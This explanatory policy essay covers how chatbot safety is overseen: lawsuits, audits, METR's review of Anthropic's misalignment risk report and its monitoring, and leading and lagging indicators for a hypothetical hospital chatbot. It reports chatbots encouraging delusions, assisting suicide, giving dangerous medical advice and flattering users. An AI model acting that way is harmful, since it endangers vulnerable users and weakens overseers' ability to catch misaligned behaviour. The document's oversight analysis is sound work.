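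Lawmakers could prevent internal analysis, such as a report in which staff speculate about their own mistakes, from being used in court. The facts, including the conversations, versions, test results and dates, would remain available. Staff would have one less reason to avoid writing frankly, and the company still couldn't hide what its chatbot told a user.

### The attorneys general sue

Lawsuits have so far revealed more about chatbot failures than reporting laws have. The Raine family's complaint included figures on how often OpenAI's software had flagged their son's messages, and the Tumbler Ridge litigation led a judge to release the attacker's chat logs. None of the laws in the table would have made this information public.

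Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, following Florida's suit in June, according to Tech Policy Press' *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. The complaints describe a chatbot that encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI points to its "industry-leading age-specific protections" and says it wants to work with the states on industry-wide policies. It also faces more than a dozen private suits over alleged harms.

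A claim of this kind depends on the difference between what a company told the public and what it knew, so the best evidence will be in test results, user complaints, flags and staff warnings. If the cases get far enough, OpenAI may have to hand over many of the records that good oversight produces. The states also don't need to show that any event met the definition of a critical safety incident, so they can pursue harms that California's and New York's reporting laws don't cover.

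Litigation reveals faults slowly and selectively. Each side picks the figures that best support its case, and a court may take years to test them. Wei and Heim note that manufacturers of other products have used confidential settlements and broad protective orders to keep defects from the public. If OpenAI settled on such terms, other companies would learn little about which safeguards had failed.

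### Auditors before standards

The White House has chosen voluntary commitments. Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. These deadlines implement the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the companies signed with President Trump on 29 September. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI.

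The auditors are supposed to be in place a month before the standards. In January they can, for example, check whether a company follows its own procedures. But an auditor who finds a four-week backlog in a review queue can't call it a violation until someone has set a limit. Few methods for monitoring AI systems have been validated, so standards written in a few weeks may mostly require documents, because checking documents is easier than testing whether a control works.

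The value of an outside audit also depends on how independent the auditor is. The European code defines an independent external party as one that has no financial, operational or management dependence on the company and is free to reach its own conclusions. A small firm that earns most of its income from the AI company it audits would fail that test. A company could also replace a strict auditor with a lenient one. Appointing auditors for a fixed term of several years would make this harder, as would having the board, rather than the managers under audit, choose them.

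The accord covers AI developers and a chipmaker, but not the airlines, charities and hospitals that offer chatbots to the public. An auditor of OpenAI, for example, would have no reason to check whether a hospital's database still lists a closed clinic.

### METR reads Anthropic's risk report

In October 2026, METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic had produced most of the evidence, a difficulty that also faces anyone who audits a chatbot for other dangers, such as bad advice to a patient.

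METR's *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low. METR based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and gave less credit than Anthropic did to the company's safeguards and training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

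The reason a model is judged safe determines how long that verdict remains valid. If it is safe because it can't do much damage, a more capable successor needs a completely new assessment. The hospital could likewise misjudge its chest-pain filter. A year without a death may mean that the filter works, or only that few patients with chest pain have used the chatbot. If few have, the record wouldn't show that the filter will protect heart patients once the hospital advertises the service to them.

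METR also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version. These led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone reading only the published report could not have discovered this. Anthropic deserves some credit for showing METR unflattering material, but the public has to rely on METR's account of what the examples contained.

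METR could judge whether the evidence supported the claim, but it couldn't make up for tests that might miss the problem. An auditor of a chatbot can sometimes also produce new evidence, as New York City's auditors did with MyCity. The hospital's auditor could draw a fresh random sample of conversations, have an outside pharmacist read it, and run chest-pain messages that the engineers have never seen. The contract should guarantee the auditor access to the complete records and the right to publish the findings, because a hospital that has just received a bad result will be reluctant to grant either.

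## Which indicators to track

Auditors may see a company's records, but the public usually gets only a few totals. On 30 October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September. It also promised a Community Safety Report every six months, but did not say which figures the reports will include. The first is due in early 2027 and will cover the second half of 2026. The choice of figures matters because the wrong ones can make a dangerous operation look safe, as they did at a Texas oil refinery in 2005.

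### More than 200 police referrals

OpenAI says its referrals to law enforcement help to disrupt violent plots. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company did not report a total for any earlier quarter, the number of users or conversations, the countries or the outcomes.

Without a figure for an earlier quarter, nobody can tell whether 200 referrals is a rise or a fall. Even a rise would be hard to interpret, because OpenAI had loosened its criteria for referrals by February 2026. A bigger problem is that the number of users who make threats is unknown. ChatGPT has 900 million weekly users, so 200 referrals come to about one for every 4.5 million of them. That could mean that very few users threaten anyone, or that OpenAI misses most of those who do. Finding out would require checking a sample of unflagged conversations.

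As evidence of outcomes, OpenAI linked to two news reports. One concerns a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's justice ministry. According to Rijo, the man spent 54 days in custody and was released on 13 August with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies his guilt and argues that investigators received his messages without ChatGPT's replies. These dates imply that he was arrested around 20 June, so the referral can't be among those OpenAI counted for July to September. The referral may have saved a child's life, but this is only one case, and it is unresolved.

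Later totals may be hard to compare with this one. *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ChatGPT will be able to end a conversation when someone seems fixated on violence. If the conversation ends before the user names a target, reviewers will have less evidence and may refer fewer people, even if just as many are dangerous.

OpenAI already publishes the outcomes of government requests. For the second half of 2025, it listed 224 requests for data other than conversation content, and disclosed data in response to 146 of them, covering 307 accounts. It could publish a similar table for referrals to police, showing the number of accounts investigated, the number referred and the number police acted on. The last figure depends on police reporting back, so the table would also need a column for referrals with no reply.

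### What a count of child-safety reports includes

American companies must report suspected child sexual abuse material to the CyberTipline, which the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children runs. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* gives the company's latest totals, and Briefly's *OpenAI's child exploitation reports increased sharply this year* gives the 2024 totals.

| Period | Reports | Pieces of content | Pieces per report |
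|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2024 | 947 | 3,252 | 3.4 |
| January–June 2025 | 75,027 | 74,559 | 1.0 |
| January–June 2026 | 126,597 | 126,226 | 1.0 |

Between 2024 and 2025 the number of reports rose 79-fold, but the amount of content rose only 23-fold. OpenAI may have started filing a separate report for each item, which would explain much of the difference. OpenAI says in its notes on the 2025 figures that one user or one image can lead to several reports, and that the total includes follow-up reports. The figures therefore don't show how many people offended or how many children were harmed.

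Better detection also raises the count. OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* describes a new tool for finding such material, released in November 2026. If the tool works, reports may rise without any increase in abuse. A change in the law can have the same effect. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* records a 323 per cent rise in reports of child sex trafficking across all companies, after a 2024 law required companies to report it.

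Amazon's figures show that a bare count can badly mislead. In the first half of 2025, Amazon sent NCMEC about 380,000 reports with the "Generative AI" box ticked. Newspapers described a flood of AI-made abuse images, and a press release for a Senate bill repeated the claim. Pfefferkorn explains in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* that none of the reports concerned AI-generated material. Amazon had scanned the data it used to train its models and found possible matches with known images, but it had set the matching threshold so loosely that many were false. The misunderstanding lasted about six months because the form had one box for several different events.

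NCMEC's own measures of report quality are more useful than report totals. NCMEC records whether a report contains enough information for police to act, and it names 12 companies whose reports mostly lacked the information needed to locate the offence. The list includes xAI and Character Technologies, the maker of Character.AI, but not OpenAI. OpenAI's absence from the list is better evidence that its reports help the police than the total of 126,597.

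### A "best ever" injury rate at Texas City

On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City restarted a tower that separates liquid hydrocarbons. They pumped in flammable liquid for more than three hours without letting any out. The gauge showed the level falling while the tower was overfilling. Liquid shot out of a stack and evaporated, and an idling pickup truck probably ignited the vapour. The explosion killed 15 people in and around nearby trailers and injured 180.

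The Texas City refinery's injury figures were excellent before the explosion. According to the CSB, the American agency that investigates chemical accidents, managers reported a "best ever" injury rate in July 2004. Senior executives considered intervening but didn't, because injuries had fallen. Six days before the explosion, the refinery's head told supervisors that safety performance so far that year "may be the best ever".

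An injury rate mostly reflects frequent, fairly small accidents such as falls. Process safety, the prevention of fires, explosions and leaks, needs other measures. Some of BP's were getting worse. Leaks and similar releases rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004, while the share of process safety tasks that staff completed fell from 95 to 79 per cent, against a target of 90. BP collected these figures but did not use them to manage the refinery.

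The workplace safety regulator, OSHA, made a similar mistake. CSB found that OSHA concentrated its inspections on sites with high injury rates, which left less attention for rare disasters. Insurance Journal (2012) reported that BP and its drilling contractor were also focusing on injury rates before the 2010 Deepwater Horizon disaster.

For a chatbot, the nearest equivalent of the injury rate is probably the number of complaints. The hospital group could halve its complaints by correcting the chatbot's answers about opening hours and parking charges, while the chatbot kept telling the same number of heart patients to wait. Flagging software that stops recognising the names of medicines is like the faulty gauge, so staff also have to test the tools they measure with.

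### Two kinds of indicator for each control

*Developing process safety indicators* (2006), a guide from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, recommends at least one leading and one lagging indicator for every critical control, a combination it calls "dual assurance". A lagging indicator shows that a desired safety outcome was not achieved, as when a patient with chest pain gets a routine appointment. A leading indicator comes from a routine check that an important control is working as intended.

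The hospital would first define the goal of its chest-pain filter, which is that no patient with chest pain gets a routine slot. The lagging indicator is the number of patients with chest pain who do get a routine slot, per 1,000 conversations that mention chest pain. The leading indicator is the share of nights on which all 300 test messages ran and the filter caught every one. Management then sets a tolerance, which is the point at which it must be told of a deviation. HSE advises against letting the person responsible for the control set the tolerance, since that person could choose a limit that is easy to meet.

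If the nightly test results are good but patients with urgent symptoms still get routine slots, the control probably doesn't work in practice. The test messages may say "chest pain", for example, while patients write that it feels like an elephant is sitting on them. If the test results are poor but no patient comes to harm, HSE suggests that the leading indicator is too far removed from what keeps people safe.

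Luck is another explanation for the second pattern, especially when the harm is rare. Suppose the filter stops working for a week and ten patients having a heart emergency write to the chatbot, which has a 5 per cent chance of telling each of them to wait. There is a 60 per cent chance that it tells none of them to wait (0.95 to the power of 10). The hospital should repair the filter without waiting for patients to be harmed.

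The evidence for this approach comes mostly from studies of disasters. A refinery with equally bad figures but no explosion would not have had a 300-page investigation. Safety+Health's *Chemical Safety Board marks 20th anniversary of Texas City refinery explosion* lists the tracking of safety indicators among the industry's advances since 2005, but wider use doesn't show how many accidents the indicators prevented. Still, BP's executives based a decision on the wrong figure when better ones were available, which is a good reason to look at both kinds.

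### Twelve indicators for a chatbot

The following measures suit the hospital's chatbot. "Established" means people already use the measure in the field named, though not necessarily for chatbots. "Inference" means the measure follows from recent chatbot failures and has no track record. The triggers are starting points for the hospital's management to adjust.

These five lagging indicators concern harm and mistakes that have already happened:

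| Indicator | Formula | Trigger for action | How it misleads | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm prevalence, by severity | Estimated harmful conversations of each severity ÷ all conversations | Any severe case in the random sample, or a doubling of the overall rate | A small sample can easily miss rare, severe harm | Established in statistics |
| Time to correction | Median time from the first report or flag to a tested repair, over all confirmed incidents | A severe fault still uncorrected after 24 hours | It leaves out the time before anybody noticed | Established in software operations |
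| Repeat incidents | Incidents with the same cause as one closed in the past year ÷ all incidents | Any severe repeat | If staff define causes narrowly, every incident looks new | Established in industrial safety |
| Incidents absent from the register | Incidents whose hazard had no row beforehand ÷ all incidents | More than 20% in a month | A row that says "wrong answer" covers everything | Inference |
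| Overturned appeals | Decisions reversed ÷ appeals decided | More than 15%, or none in 50 appeals | Few people appeal, and the second reviewer may simply agree with the first | Established in content moderation |

The other seven are leading indicators, which check whether the oversight itself works:

| Indicator | Formula | Trigger for action | How it misleads | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Harmful flagged conversations ÷ (those + the estimate from an unflagged random sample) | Below 50% | One or two cases in the sample can change it greatly | Established in machine learning |
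| Precision | Harmful flagged conversations ÷ all flagged conversations reviewed | Below 5% | It rises if the software flags only obvious cases | Established in machine learning |
| Time to human decision | Median time from first report or flag to a person's recorded decision, over all severe cases received | More than one hour | A good median can hide a few forgotten cases | Established in complaints handling |
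| Age of the oldest severe case | Time since the first report or flag in the longest-open severe case; no denominator | More than one day | Staff can relabel the case as minor | Established for waiting lists |
| Reviewer agreement | Krippendorff's alpha, over conversations that two people rated separately | Below 0.7 | Reviewers can agree and both be wrong | Established in research |
| Overdue controls | Controls with a late installation or check ÷ all controls due | Any overdue control on a severe hazard | Someone can move the deadline or tick the box | Established in industrial safety |
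| Releases approved over dissent | Major releases with an unresolved written objection ÷ all major releases | Any such release | Zero may mean that nobody dares to object | Inference |

Most conversations are harmless, so reviewers will often agree by chance, and the measure of agreement needs to correct for this. Suppose two nurses read the same 200 conversations. They agree that 190 are harmless and two are harmful, and each marks four others as harmful that the other nurse considers harmless. They agree on 96 per cent of all conversations, but on only two of the ten that at least one of them marked as harmful. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, is only 0.31.

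The last row is based on OpenAI's launch of a flattering version of ChatGPT although some of its testers had doubts. A single such release doesn't prove that anyone decided badly. If the hospital makes three such releases in a year and two of them cause incidents, it has a reason to give objectors more power. It should also count written objections, because this indicator will be zero if nobody objects.

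Twelve figures are too many for a hospital's senior managers. HSE warns that busy managers lose interest in long lists and recommends a single sheet showing deviations and trends. The medical director could get five figures: the prevalence of severe harm, recall, the oldest severe case, overdue controls, and releases approved over dissent. The oversight team would use the other seven to find out why one of the five had changed.

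### A month in which reports rise and safety improves

Suppose that in late March the hospital's engineers fix several faults and add more medicine names to the flagging software. In April the hospital makes the report button larger and promises every patient a reply. It counts each month as four weeks, or 200,000 conversations, and reviewers read a random 4,000 of the unflagged ones.

| Figure | March | April |
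|---|---|---|
| User reports | 800 | 1,300 |
| Flagged conversations | 2,000 | 2,400 |
| Harmful conversations among those flagged | 160 | 210 |
| Harmful conversations in the unflagged sample | 12 | 3 |
| Estimated harmful conversations in total | 754 | 358 |
| Harm prevalence | 0.38% | 0.18% |
| Precision | 8% | 8.8% |
| Recall | 21% | 59% |
| Age of the oldest severe case | 9 days | 1 day |
| Overdue controls | 6 of 40 (15%) | 2 of 40 (5%) |
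| Incidents absent from the register | 5 of 20 (25%) | 9 of 30 (30%) |

The month looks worse in the first three rows. Reports rose by more than 60 per cent, and staff confirmed 50 more harmful conversations. A manager who saw only these figures might undo the repairs.

The unflagged sample gives the opposite result. Scaled up, it implies about 594 unflagged harmful conversations in March and 148 in April. When flagged harmful conversations are included, the total fell by roughly half, and the software caught a much larger share of them. If nothing had changed between the months, a drop in the sample from 12 to 3, or a steeper one, would occur by chance about once in 57 tries. This is good evidence of an improvement, though its exact size is uncertain.

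The hospital can't yet tell whether severe harm fell, rose or stayed the same between March and April. In March, staff found 20 severe cases among the flagged conversations and one in the sample, which suggests about 70 in total. Because the sample contained only one case, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 21 to almost 300. In April, they found 30 among the flagged conversations and none in the sample, so the total was at least 30 and could have been nearly 180. These ranges overlap too much to show whether the number changed. The medical director should be told this plainly, along with the results of the nightly chest-pain tests, which don't depend on such rare events.

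The oldest case in March shows why tracking the median review time isn't enough. Reviewers decided 18 of the 20 severe flagged cases within an hour, so the median was well within the hospital's limit. They overlooked the other two, one of them for nine days.

The share of incidents absent from the register rose slightly, possibly because the larger button brought in complaints about hazards nobody had imagined. It was above the 20 per cent trigger in both months, so the safety officer should hold another hazard workshop, which will be useful because of the extra reports.

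### How targets change the figures

Once people's pay or reputation depends on a figure, they have a reason to improve it by the easiest route, a problem often called Goodhart's law. For example, if reviewers must close 95 per cent of cases within a day, a reviewer with 20 cases left at five o'clock can close them all as "no action needed". The time to decision improves, but a patient who has taken too many tablets gets no call. The hospital can guard against this by having a second person reread a random 5 per cent of closed cases and publishing, alongside the speed figure, how many had to be reopened.

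A target for fewer incidents discourages people from reporting them. Texas City's safety plan for 2005 warned that the site was "not reporting all incidents in fear of consequences". The CSB found eight earlier releases from the equipment that later caused the explosion. Three were in none of BP's databases, and BP had investigated only two as safety incidents. The hospital should therefore never set a target for the number of user reports or confirmed incidents. It can set one for the rate of harmful conversations in the random sample, because staff can't lower that rate by reading fewer conversations. If they read 2,000 instead of 4,000, they will find about half as many harmful ones, but the rate will stay roughly the same.

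Rates still depend on what reviewers count as harm. If they decided that bad advice is harmful only when the patient followed it, prevalence would fall even if the chatbot hadn't changed. To detect this, the hospital can have reviewers rate the same 100 old conversations each quarter, mixed into their normal work. If they marked 40 as harmful in January and only 25 in July, their definition of harm has changed.

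The same pressures apply to police referrals. OpenAI's staff have a reason to refer doubtful cases if they see a high total as proof of vigilance, while the company has a reason to refer fewer if journalists treat a high total as proof that ChatGPT attracts violent people. The Community Safety Report should give the share of referrals that led to no further action and the number of known attackers whose accounts the company missed. Publishing both would make it harder for the company to improve one figure by worsening the other.

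Targets don't always do harm. BP dropped the completion of process safety tasks from its bonus formula in 2003, and the process safety manager at its Texas City refinery said the completion rate had fallen since then. People evidently gave the tasks more attention when their bonuses depended on them. But the refinery also had what the CSB calls a "check the box" mentality, in which staff signed off steps they had not carried out, so a high completion rate could have included work that was never done. If the hospital rewards anything, it should reward controls that pass a test set by someone outside the team.

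An outside test can also show that a promised safeguard rarely works. In November 2026 a campaign group, the Center for Countering Digital Harm, posed as children in distress to test ChatGPT's promised protections. Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026) reports that ChatGPT almost never sent the promised alerts to parents. A company could look diligent by publishing the number of alerts it had sent, because that number would leave out the alerts it should have sent but didn't. The group's figure of 41 per cent harmful responses comes from tests of the safeguards, not from ordinary use.

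### What a small deployer can manage

A village medical practice whose chatbot has 100 conversations a week can read them all in about five hours. The practice then knows how many went wrong, as far as its reader can judge, and doesn't need to estimate recall.

Reading all 300 of a week's conversations takes 15 hours, which is probably too much for a practice manager with other work. If the manager instead spends three hours a week reading 60 at random and finds no harm in four weeks, the rate of harm could still be as high as 1.25 per cent, or 15 of the month's 1,200 conversations. A practice of this size can't measure rare harm, and it would waste time measuring recall or reviewer agreement because it has only one reader and perhaps two harmful conversations a month.

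The manager could instead keep four figures on one page: how many randomly chosen conversations someone read and how many of those were harmful, the age of the oldest severe case, the number of overdue controls, and the time from each first report to its correction. A weekly run of 30 test questions about emergencies and medicines would add a leading indicator for the worst hazards. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* also advises developers to write down who reviews reports, how to escalate urgent ones and who may decide what to do. A small practice could fit this on the back of the same page, along with the name of someone to cover when the manager is on holiday.

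The supplier should provide what the practice can't measure, such as the recall of its filters, with the date and size of the test. It should also list the faults that other customers have reported. If the supplier won't do this, or nobody at the practice has three hours a week for this work, the practice can limit the chatbot to questions about opening hours and appointments and have it send every question about symptoms to a nurse. The practice would still have to test that the chatbot sends those questions on.
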